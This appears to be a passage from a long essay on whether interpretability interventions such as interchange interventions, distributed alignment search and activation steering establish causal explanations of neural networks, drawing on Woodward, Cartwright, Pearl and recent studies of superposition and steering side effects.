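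In practice, researchers have to find such a recoding by training it on limited data. Sutter and colleagues tried this on the two-pairs task, using a ten-layer recoding network on a three-layer network. With rotations alone, the match with the obvious algorithm got much worse in the third layer, which had seemed to show where the network does its comparing. The flexible recoding gave a nearly perfect match in every layer. The most complex recodings also scored over 80 per cent on untrained networks with random weights. The theorem does not cover those networks, because they don't solve the task.

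Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on the name-completion task from the mediation studies. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but flexible recodings of untrained models scored 100 per cent at every size. On the two-pairs task, however, an algorithm that only copies the first object and does everything else in one step never scored much above chance. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their recoding network was too small for it.

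### How many explanations fit

Problems can also arise without flexible recodings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether either "first but not second" or "second but not first" is true.

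The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched their intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, some for each algorithm. They also tried the reverse, first finding parts of the network that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the units in those parts as logical operations. They found 85 such parts, with 45,543 consistent interpretations in total.

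As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping. The mappings assigned whole units to variables without rotation, so banning exotic recodings would not have reduced the count.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there are few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Nobody can count all the explanations for a language model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone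 who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should explain why it would.

### Restricting the recoding

The most common reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear recodings, such as rotations. Their own results give this restriction some support. In the largest Pythia model, linear recodings came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and they improved roughly as the model did. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the intuition. They add that linear recodings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so linear recodings too may have been learning the task.

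The restriction would be a mistake if networks store some variables non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in the same year that nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly.

A restricted search can fail, so its successes provide some evidence. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the carry in column addition, the 1 that moves to the next column when the digits add up to more than 9. The researchers trained rotations on 1,024 pairs of problems for each of two versions of a model. On 64 new pairs, swapping the supposed carry produced the right answer 1.6 per cent of the time in one version and 12.5 per cent in the other. The models may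 have no such variable, or they may store it in a form that rotations cannot isolate.

Successes are harder to interpret, even with linear recodings. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra unit that registers whether the subject of a sentence is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose that "The man next to the counter" gives −1 for gender and −0.5 for number, and "The woman next to the counter" gives 1 and −0.5, where a negative number value means a singular verb. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one new axis runs diagonally between gender and number. Replacing the man's position on that axis with the woman's adds 1 to both of his values. The number value becomes 0.5, and the model continues the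 man's sentence with "are".

In this model, editing what looked like a gender variable changed the verb, although gender has no influence on verbs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature, because it combines a direction that distinguishes the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. They report that distributed alignment search also finds parasite features in trained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it uses linear recodings only slightly more flexible than rotations.

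Unedited sentences would expose the absurd hypothesis about gender, since the model writes "is" after "the woman" as well. Other cases are harder to catch. Here is one more network that adds three numbers:

- a = x1 + x2 + x3
- b = x1 + x2 − x3
- y = a

The network adds all three inputs in one step, and nothing uses b. But half of a + b is always x1 + x2, and half of a − b is always x3. These new axes are the old ones turned by 45 degrees, apart from a change of scale. On the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping the first new coordinate sets a to 12 and b to 6, so the output is 12. The network passes this test on every pair of inputs, so it appears to add the first two numbers before the third.

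The edit affects the output only through a, so whether Woodward's amendment permits that route depends on the mapping. If a is part of the variable S, the amendment permits it. If a is simply the total, and S only reflects someone's choice of axes, then the experiment changed only the total. Further edits to a and b cannot decide between the two descriptions, because both give the right output for any values of a and b.

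### Generalisation and choice of variables

Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a logic circuit with the same peculiarity. They grant that many people would deny that it carries out the two-step algorithm. But a researcher can use the mapping to work out correctly what would happen if things were different, and to control the circuit one variable at a time. Interventionists ask for little else from an explanation, so Geiger, Harding and Icard lean towards accepting that the circuit implements the algorithm. They even see a benefit in the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, since it provides a recipe for controlling a network in terms that people understand.

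They take a similar view of what a variable represents. They adopt an account on which an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. In their view, the odd circuit meets all three conditions. So does S in the one-step adder, if changing S counts as changing something the network uses.

In their view, these cases may lack generalisation. Researchers see only a small sample of what a system does, and they want an explanation that predicts the rest. Suppose a child solves the two-pairs task with shapes and faces, and the proposed explanation is that she compares each pair and then compares the results. If so, she should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. If she can't, the explanation was wrong or too broad. Similarly, a mapping fitted to one set of prompts should still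 work on prompts of a different kind. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which causal variables found with linear recodings helped predict how language models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task.

This requirement does eliminate some bad mappings. When Sutter and colleagues tested their flexible recodings on sentences with names that had not appeared in training, the scores were low. The perfect scores for untrained models came from sentences that used the same names as in training. A flexible recoding that has memorised its examples will usually score low on new ones.

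The one-step adder passes the test of generalisation, because its mapping is exact for all numbers. Changing the weights provides a further test. If someone doubles the weight from x1 to a, the recoded variables become S = 1.5·x1 + x2 and w = x3 + 0.5·x1, where w used to equal x3. One change to the network has altered two equations of the algorithm. Woodward rejects rewritten systems of equations for this failure of coefficient invariance. A network with separate units for S and w would pass, because the weights into one unit don't affect the other. However, a network that spreads a variable over several units can fail even if it uses that variable. The adder with units u and v does use both S and w, but doubling the weight from x3 to v also changes both equations. Failing the test is therefore a reason to doubt the mapping, but it doesn't prove that the variable is an artefact.

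*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends three safeguards against contrived mappings: using separate groups of units for separate variables, penalizing mappings that assume real influences are absent, and editing several variables at once. It acknowledges that these safeguards reduce the problem but do not eliminate it.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without naming the algorithm. They compare the networks' activations with those of variants that should work in the same way. They tried this on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the six methods they built sort the numbers, and two count them. The average similarity score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting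 methods. On the name-completion task, the scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies of how those models do the task.

Sun and Toneva's method also relies on linearity, because it measures similarity by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's. For the language models, they made the variants by altering components that earlier work had placed outside the relevant circuit, but Méloux and colleagues have shown that a network can contain many working circuits. Knowing that two models compute their outputs in the same way also does not show whether that computation involves a goal.

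Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that uniqueness doesn't matter. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists see no need to reject either. For someone who only wants to control a network, several explanations that work equally well are no worse than one. But if an edit makes the flight-booking model choose the fastest route, one mapping may describe this as a change of goal and another as a change in what the model believes about fares. The two descriptions may predict the same bookings throughout the test set but different answers when a customer asks which ticket is cheapest.

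## The view that the assumptions fail

Both positions so far accept modularity as the right standard but disagree about which variables have to meet it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2001) rejects the standard, arguing in *Modularity* that many ordinary machines work by cause and effect without being modular. If she is right, a model's goal might cause its behaviour even if nothing could change the goal without also changing the model's beliefs.

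### A toaster and a carburettor

Cartwright distinguishes Pearl's sense of "modular" from another, in which each effect has a private cause that affects other things only through that effect. Her 2001 paper is about private causes, which are the u's in these equations:

- x1 = u1
- x2 = a·x1 + u2
- x3 = b·x1 + c·x2 + u3

Cartwright calls such a system "epistemically convenient" if the u's vary independently of one another and none of them is always zero. A researcher can then test whether x2 affects x3 by varying u2, keeping u1 and u3 fixed, and watching x3. Given some natural assumptions, Cartwright proves that a causal hypothesis about such a system is correct exactly when it predicts the results of these variations.

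Engineers can sometimes add a cause that acts directly on only one part of a system. Woodward's *Invariance, Modularity, and All That* borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, in which a salt solution flows through pipes and mixing chambers. An engineer can add a pipe to one chamber and change the salt concentration there without affecting the chambers upstream.

When the toast in a toaster is done, a sensor expands in the heat and completes a circuit, a catch releases a lever, and the lever pushes the toast rack open. The lever's movement causes the rack's movement, but the two are bolted together, so nothing can move the rack without the lever while the toaster is intact.

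Hausman argues that the complete cause of any effect includes many helping factors and the absence of many disturbances, so two effects will rarely share all of them. Cartwright rejects the suggestion that the bolt could be the rack's private cause, because the bolt is part of what makes the toaster work as it does and is not one of the causes operating inside it. The bolt would also be useless for testing, because it is always in place in properly made toasters and so never varies. Some factory toasters will have loose bolts, but they may well have other faults too. Disturbances are also unsuitable, because the test needs something that adds to the lever's push, and disturbances often destroy the connection between lever and rack.

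Without intervention, a network is not epistemically convenient, because earlier units completely determine each hidden unit, so its u is always zero. But a researcher can make u nonzero by steering. For single activations, then, a network is more like the salt pipes than the toaster.

The carburettor is a harder case, because it also lacks modularity in Pearl's sense. Cartwright, in *Causation*, points out that several of the laws governing a carburettor depend on the shape of the same chamber. Widening the air passage to let in more fuel will probably be counterproductive, because it also changes the drop in air pressure that sucks the fuel in. Engineers could give every connection its own mechanism, as in a circuit diagram that Pearl has used to illustrate modularity, but this would waste space and materials.

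Training may similarly reuse weights or let features overlap. The flight-booking model's goal and its beliefs about fares might then depend on the same weights, just as the carburettor's laws depend on the same chamber. Being able to set a single activation does not rule this out.

### Tests and truth conditions

Cartwright suspects that defenders of modularity have turned a good test for causation into a condition for a causal claim to be true. Suppose engineers seal a mechanism in a vacuum so that nobody can affect one step without affecting all the others. If causation required modularity, either such a device would be impossible or its steps would not cause one another, and neither seems plausible.

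She adds that even the test doesn't need a private cause. Suppose a treatment shortens an illness by five days, and the experience of being treated accounts for two of them. The drug itself then accounts for the other three. In general, a researcher who manipulates X observes

total change in Y = effect through X + effect by other routes

and has to know the last term in order to work out the one before it. In an epistemically convenient system the last term is zero, but the researcher has to know that too. Doctors don't usually deal with the placebo effect by looking for a way to deliver the drug that has no psychological effects. They give the control group a dummy treatment that has the same psychological effects, and compare the two groups.

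In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward answers that interventionism does not require that anyone can carry out the test. A causal claim is true if the right counterfactual about an intervention is true, and observational data can also support the claim. The toaster's lever and rack always move together, so no experiment on an intact toaster can show which of them breaks the circuit. But we can work out from mechanics what would happen if the lever moved without the rack, so the question has an answer. The same reply applies to the sealed device.

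This answers the charge that interventionism confuses truth with testing, but it doesn't answer Cartwright's point about evidence. To work out what would happen to the rack if the bolt were loose, we usually rely on what we already know about the causal connections in the toaster. The counterfactual may explain what the causal claim means, but it gives us no independent way to find out whether the claim is true. Well-established physics provides the causal knowledge we need for toasters and tides, but for a model's goal, researchers would need experimental evidence about side effects.

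### Hausman and Woodward's proof

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, also tried to derive a stronger principle, the causal Markov condition, from the idea of manipulation. The condition says that once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. For example, someone who knows the atmospheric pressure learns nothing more about the coming storm from the barometer. Hausman and Woodward argued that rejecting this condition means also rejecting the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

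Cartwright thinks the causal Markov condition fails when a probabilistic cause produces by-products. Suppose a process makes a chemical eight times in ten and gives off a gas exactly when it does. Even if we already know the process is running, we can tell from the gas whether it has made the chemical, although neither product causes the other.

Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, acknowledged that Cartwright's comments had exposed gaps in their argument. They rebuilt it and questioned whether by-products typically violate the causal Markov condition. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they added that violations would conflict with the common expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously. Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, found their argument invalid and its conclusion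 much weaker than the Markov condition. He thought a different formulation of modularity would make the argument valid but doubted that the result would teach us much. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, also called the proof invalid. She added that its premise is about what follows when a relation passes a certain test, not about whether causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

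The proof is therefore a weak basis for claiming that all causal systems are modular. But Woodward's definition of an intervention does not depend on the proof, and the dispute hardly affects neural networks. If we treat the whole input as one variable, the Markov condition holds trivially, because a unit's direct causes completely determine its value and no other variable can add information about it.

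### Attention weights as explanations

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) argue in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* that the interventionist assumptions fail in language models. Their argument concerns attention, which gives each word a weight and combines the words' vectors in proportion to those weights. In the text classifiers they discuss, attention was the final layer. Researchers often displayed the weights as heat maps and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the classifier's decision.

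Two experiments from 2019 had cast doubt on this practice. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace scrambled the attention weights and found that performance sometimes didn't suffer. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output unchanged. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith found that they could sometimes set more than 90 per cent of attention weights to zero without affecting performance.

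Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year. They showed that some of the tasks were so easy that a model giving every word equal weight did just as well, so those tasks were poor tests of attention. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention layer while keeping the rest of the model fixed, although training adjusts all the layers together. When Wiegreffe and Pinter required the alternative attention weights to be consistent with a trained model, they could change them much less without changing the output.

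Grimsley and colleagues go further than either side and argue that attention weights cannot, in principle, provide causal explanations because the networks are too deep. They accept that the experiments attempt to intervene by changing a variable and observing the output. But they say an intervention must be surgical, meaning that all other relevant variables stay constant. The attention layer works on the results of long calculations in earlier layers, and the experiments do not control this whole system. The interventions are therefore not surgical, and without surgical interventions nobody can establish how the output depends on attention.

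Their requirement is stricter than Woodward's. In their diagram, D affects H only through other variables. Nobody can hold those variables constant, change D and still see a change in H, so they conclude that surgical intervention cannot explain the relationship. But M4 exempts variables on the path from the cause to the effect. By the stricter standard, we could not show that turning the knob of a gas grill cooks the meat, because the knob works only through the gas and the flame. Holding the intermediate variables fixed instead tests whether D also affects H directly.

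The attention layer's dependence on earlier layers also does not matter, because overwriting the attention weights cuts this connection, as M1 requires, and leaves the earlier layers as they were. An edit can also be a proper intervention without changing the output. If a classifier gives the same answer with scrambled weights, the obvious conclusion is that its answer does not depend much on the weights for that input. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is instead about whether we can learn anything about how the model normally works from weights it would never produce.

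Grimsley and colleagues have a stronger argument about the heat maps. They note that the relationship between input words and attention weights is unstable. By the final layer, the vector at the position of "terrible" may also contain information from the surrounding words. An edit to the attention weight at that position can therefore be a clean intervention on the weight without being one on the word.

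Another complication, which they don't mention, is that attention weights normally add up to 1. Suppose three words have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a researcher removes the first and rescales the other two, they become 0.75 and 0.25, and any change in the output may be due to those increases. The rescaling ties the weights together much as the bolt ties the rack to the lever, except that the researcher can choose not to rescale.

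Later methods have weakened the argument. Grimsley and colleagues wrote that explanation is impossible without the ability to manipulate all the relevant variables or hold them constant. Anyone with a model's weights and code can do both to its activations. A researcher can patch a single attention head and, if necessary, freeze any other components at their original values. Researchers have used such experiments to find heads with specific effects, including the two that carry information about which pair contains the answer. These effects depend on the rest of the network, but they are still causal. Reading causes directly from attention weights is still a mistake, but experiments on attention can support causal explanations.

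Grimsley and colleagues also argue that explanation becomes impossible once a causal chain has more variables than a person can keep track of. That may be a fair objection to explaining a network unit by unit. But a drug trial can show that a drug works even if nobody could follow every molecule involved. Researchers also use causal abstraction to look for a description of a network short enough to follow.

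### If modularity does fail

Grimsley and colleagues recommend explanations that do not cite causes. Their standard example is the bridges of Königsberg. Nobody could cross every bridge exactly once in a single walk, and the explanation is a mathematical fact about how the bridges connected the parts of the city. Geometry similarly explains why features in superposition must overlap however training goes. Another kind of explanation shows why several systems all do the same thing despite their differences. But these explanations cannot replace the claim that an edit changed a model's goal, because that claim is itself causal.

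Cartwright instead keeps causation but denies that all causal laws have one thing in common. In a carburettor, pistons suck in air and a valve lets it through, and we lose information if we say only that one thing causes another. In her view, whether something counts as a cause depends on what we want to know. A travel company may need to know only that adding a certain vector reliably makes its booking model choose faster routes, but someone who wants to predict what the model will do when it plans deliveries needs to know what changed inside it.

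Woodward maintains that causal claims do share a common content, which is what would happen under interventions. Rival accounts of causation sometimes conflict with his. When a plant dies for lack of water, an interventionist says the gardener's failure to water it caused the death, but on an account that requires a transfer of energy from cause to effect, it did not. Woodward admits that he relies on a single criterion but says Cartwright has no uncontroversial case in which it gives the wrong answer.

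Even if no clean intervention on a goal is possible, a fat-handed one can still provide evidence, as long as researchers can measure its side effects. Suppose steering increases the share of fastest-route bookings by 40 percentage points. In a separate experiment, researchers give the model false information about fares that changes its beliefs as much as the steering did, and the share rises by 15 points. If the steering could otherwise have affected bookings only by changing the model's goal, the goal change accounts for the remaining 25 points. This calculation assumes that the two effects add up, which is often false in networks. It also requires a measure of the model's beliefs that does not depend on which tickets it buys.

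## Whether one feature can be changed without changing others

If a network stores its goal and its beliefs along overlapping directions, an edit to one may also move the other. Two dimensions and three features are enough to show the difficulty:

- v1 = (1, 0)
- v2 = (0.6, 0.8)
- v3 = (0, 1)

Later layers read each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the activation, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. Adding 2·v1 to the activation raises the reading of v1 by 2 and does not change the reading of v3, but it raises the reading of v2 by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If v2 affects the output, some of the change in the output may have come through v2, so this is a fat-handed edit to v1.

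A researcher could try another direction. Adding (1, −0.75) raises v1 by 1 and spares v2, because 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0. However, it lowers v3 by 0.75. No direction spares both, because the three readings obey the same relation in every possible activation:

reading of v2 = 0.6 × reading of v1 + 0.8 × reading of v3

If the reading of v1 changes, at least one of the others has to change too.

An edit can change one feature alone even when feature directions overlap. If the network had only v1 and v2, the edit (1, −0.75) would change v1's reading without changing v2's, even though the two directions are not at right angles. The problem arises when features outnumber dimensions. A space with n dimensions has at most n independent directions, so any further direction is a weighted sum of the others, and its reading is the same weighted sum of their readings. No edit can change just one feature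 in such a sum. A feature that is in none of these sums, perhaps because it has a dimension to itself, can still be changed alone.

Woodward allows an intervention on a higher-level variable to change the units that make it up, but this exemption does not cover the edit's effect on v2. The edit had to change v2, v3 or both, but v2 is not one of the units that make up v1. It may also have effects of its own, which we would wrongly attribute to v1 if we applied the exemption. It seems better to conclude that these three readings cannot all be variables in one modular causal model.

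An edit only has to be clean with respect to the outcome researchers are studying. Suppose v3 registers whether a quotation is open, and this makes no difference to which ticket the flight-booking model buys. Then (1, −0.75) is a clean edit to v1 with respect to bookings, though not with respect to punctuation. To establish this, the researcher has to know what v3 does, and a real network may have thousands of other features to check.

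Removing one feature can also change the reading of another. Concept erasure deletes a concept from the activations, and the simplest version subtracts their component along the concept's direction. If only v2 is present, the activation is (0.6, 0.8). Erasing v1 leaves (0, 0.8), and the reading of v2 falls from 1 to 0.64.

### Small edits and thresholds

A change in a feature's reading matters only if later layers respond to it. Suppose they respond to v2 only when its reading is above 0.7. If the activation equals v1, the reading of v2 is 0.6, so they do not respond to v2. Adding 0.1·v1 raises the reading to only 0.66, so later layers respond only to the change in v1. Adding 2·v1 raises it to 1.8, and they respond as though v2 were present. From this starting point, up to about 0.17·v1 can be added before later layers respond to v2.

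The limit depends on which other features are active. If the activation is v1 + 0.1·v3, the reading of v2 is already 0.68, and adding 0.1·v1 raises it to 0.74. If v2 is present and well above its threshold, even a tiny edit along v1 changes its reading. Erasure can do more damage. In the example above, erasing v1 reduced the reading of v2 to 0.64, which is below the threshold, so v2 switched off.

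In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn thresholds of this kind. Their networks squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions and then try to recover the list:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x records how strongly each feature is present, the columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a set of constants that the network learns. A constant of −0.7 gives the threshold in the example. One network in the paper had five features and two dimensions. When every feature was usually present, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Features that are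 rarely present seldom interfere with one another, and the ReLU and a negative constant can filter out the small amounts of interference that remain.

Large edits can cause more interference than this filter removes. In a regular pentagon, a feature at full strength raises the readings of its two neighbours by about 0.31. The features in these experiments never exceed 1, so training does little to make the network filter out increases much larger than that. Adding three units along one direction would raise the neighbours' readings by about 0.93.

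The opposite pairs also prevent a researcher from setting both features in a pair to 1. Adding one subtracts the other, and adding both gives zero, which is also the activation when neither is present. Elhage and colleagues note that a network storing features this way cannot represent the two together.

Real models have far more dimensions than toy models. Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so most overlaps could be small enough for thresholds to filter out. But they say it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), a study of a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, adds that nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real model, because that would require knowing the model's true features.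 We therefore cannot use geometry to determine how much an edit to one feature of a real model changes the others.

### When one label covers several variables

An edit can also have unpredictable effects because its target is badly defined, which is a different fault from being fat-handed. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with invented numbers for total cholesterol, where the total is medium when either LDL or HDL is high and the other is low. Setting the total to medium gives a 0.8 probability of heart disease if LDL is high, but 0.1 if HDL is high. Their other numbers imply a rate of about 0.48 in the population, so setting the total to medium could raise or lower the risk. A randomised trial would produce a single figure, with no sign that it depended on how the doctors had changed the total.

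Spirtes and Scheines then alter the example so that both ways of reaching a medium total cholesterol give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Setting total cholesterol now has a definite effect on heart disease, but it still has no definite effect on a second disease that depends on HDL alone. Whether a variable is specific enough therefore depends on the outcome being studied.

Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that obesity has a similar problem. One trial might bring people down to a certain body mass index through exercise and another through diet, and the two could find different death rates. They concluded that the effect of obesity on mortality is ill defined unless researchers specify the intervention. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that epidemiologists could then study only interventions as causes, and no longer states such as obesity or hypertension.

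Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that do(obesity = x) means a minimal change that sets obesity and leaves everything else intact. He attributes any side effects to the diet or exercise used to change obesity. He compares obesity to the pressure in a tyre, which changes only if the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas changes. We can still ask how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride without mentioning any of these. He accepts that body mass index is a coarse proxy and that several factors together would describe obesity better.

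Dong argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that total cholesterol is ambiguous, whereas Hernán and Taubman have shown only that the available interventions on obesity are fat-handed. Exercise, for example, may prolong life by routes unrelated to weight, and if researchers can measure that benefit separately, they can subtract it. Subtraction does not help with cholesterol, because LDL and HDL make up the total. Holding HDL fixed turns an intervention on the total into an intervention on LDL, so the remedy is to replace the total with its two components. Whether obesity itself has a consistent effect depends on how fat tissue causes disease, which Dong treats as a question for physiology.

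When researchers label a direction with a broad trait, the label can be ambiguous or the direction can have side effects. Suppose they find two directions that make the flight-booking model equally "cautious", according to someone who scores its replies. One makes the model double-check fares and the other makes it refuse to book. Both are forms of caution, so the label is ambiguous and the researchers should study the two behaviours separately. If the first direction also makes the replies longer, that is a side effect, because length isn't part of caution, and the researchers can try to measure it and allow for it. A label can be ambiguous even in a network without superposition, because the researchers choose it.

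### How selective edits are in practice

To measure side effects, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three open-weight language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and tracked 67 behaviours, including initiative, thoroughness and the detection of harmful intent. They computed a direction for each behaviour as the average difference between activations on prompts that express it and on prompts that suppress it. In each model, between 47 and 52 of these directions reliably changed the intended behaviour.

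The team then added each of these directions at five strengths, staying within the range where the model still wrote coherent text. Another language model scored the replies to 96 prompts from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions moved the scores by about 0.007. In the smallest model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering harmful-intent detection affected 9. The experiment could not detect effects much below 0.1 points, so pairs without a significant side effect may still have small ones.

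These percentages overstate how many of the edits are fat-handed. If a more thorough model mentions more doubts because it is more thorough, the doubts are an effect of thoroughness, and M4 permits them. Other behaviours are linked by meaning, since a reply can hardly become both more elaborate and more terse. A single pattern running from elaborate to terse explained about 64 per cent of the variation in the results. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, so it does not explain all of them. But scores on finished replies cannot show which of the remaining effects bypassed the target.

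The results also count against overlap between steering directions as the main explanation for side effects. In the example with three features, side effects are symmetrical, since adding one unit of either v1 or v2 raises the other by 0.6. But when Ong and colleagues looked at pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of pairs. For example, steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine similarity of two steering directions (their dot product when both have length 1) explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several variants explained 23 per cent.

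Researchers sometimes check that a steering direction is nearly at right angles to the direction for refusing harmful requests, and infer that steering will not weaken refusals. This check is unreliable, because Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between the similarity of the two directions and the effect of steering on refusal. Superposition may still cause many side effects, since the direction that best steers a behaviour need not be the one later layers read.

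Side effects grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering, with little sign of a threshold. But each result is an average over many prompts. Even if every reply had a sharp threshold, different prompts would cross it at different strengths, so the average could still look smooth.

Other studies have also found that stronger steering does more damage. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), the intended effect and the side effects generally increased together. The study also compared steering with asking for the behaviour in the prompt. On both models tested, no steering method had a stronger intended effect than the prompt without also having more side effects overall. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites Soo and colleagues, who found that steering below a certain strength could change behaviour while preserving the model's capabilities. This is only weak evidence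 that small edits can avoid side effects, because the flight-booking model could acquire false beliefs about fares and do just as well on a test of general ability.

Another way to look for separate features is with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

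Most of the features responded to only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over many features, and a simple classifier generally needed about ten of them to do its best. The researchers therefore expected that steering the top feature for a concept would change only that concept, but it often changed several. Steering one feature made little difference to the effect of steering another, but each could still affect unrelated concepts. A feature that responds to only one concept in the input may therefore affect several in the output, and only an intervention can reveal this.

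A direction may also mix two concepts if they often occur together in the examples used to find it. Mueller and colleagues deliberately made some concepts occur together, such as positive sentiment and science. Simple classifiers and one type of autoencoder identified the concepts about equally well until the correlation reached 0.5, and then got worse. Another type, which learns from the differences between paired sentences, still worked when the correlation was complete. If the fastest routes in the examples were usually also the cheapest, the direction found for the flight-booking model's goal might mix a preference for speed with a belief about price.

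### Which conditions are at risk

Superposition does not prevent an edit from satisfying M1 or M3. Steering violates M1 with or without superposition, but replacing the reading of v1 with a fixed value satisfies it, though this still changes the reading of v2. Comparing edited and unedited runs on the same input satisfies M3 however much the features overlap.

The conditions at risk are M2 and M4. An edit aimed at v1 violates both if it also changes v2, the network responds to that change, and v2 affects the outcome by a route that does not pass through v1. This is more likely when the edit is large compared with normal activations, when related features are already active, and when the outcome is broad, such as the whole text of a reply, which many features can influence.

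Researchers can sometimes avoid a breach. If they know the direction along which the model reads fares, they can adjust the edit so that it doesn't change that reading, as (1, −0.75) did for v2, and the side effect instead changes a feature that has no influence on bookings. They may also be able to predict side effects. Ong and colleagues used only text from unsteered models to predict whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour, and were correct in 68 to 78 per cent of the cases they flagged.

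An edit can meet all four conditions even when it is ambiguous what the edited feature represents. A drug that lowers LDL and does nothing else is a clean intervention on LDL, even if doctors record it as a treatment for total cholesterol. Similarly, an edit could meet all four conditions for a feature that makes the flight-booking model prefer shorter flights, even if researchers wrongly call that feature the goal of saving customers' time. A model with that goal would also choose a slightly longer flight to avoid a three-hour queue at the airport.

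## Whether forced activations show how a network normally works

Even an edit that changes only one feature can put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. Suppose the small network from earlier, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = h1 + 2·h2, receives only non-negative inputs. Then h2 can never be larger than h1. On the input (1, 1), h1 is 2 and h2 is 0. If a researcher sets h2 to 4, y rises from 2 to 10. The input (5, 1) also gives h2 = 4, but no non-negative input gives h1 = 2 together with h2 = 4.

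On the setting conception of intervention, it doesn't matter that no input can produce this state, because the equation for y gives a definite value for any pair of numbers and the program computes it. On the possibility-constrained conception, whether the edit is allowed depends on what "possible" means. Woodward requires only a coherent description and a theory that reliably predicts what would follow. The network's code supplies both, so the edit counts as possible in his sense. But a researcher could also require that some input be able to bring the state about, and the edit fails this stricter test.

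The right test depends on the claim. "Adding this vector makes the booking model choose the fastest route" is a claim about what the network could do. A travel company that plans to add the vector to every conversation needs only the setting conception, because its product will run in those forced states. "The booking model chooses cheap fares because of a variable in layer 12" is a claim about what the network does when nobody interferes. This claim needs the stricter test because an unnatural state may activate units that never respond to real inputs, and the result would then reflect the effects of those units.

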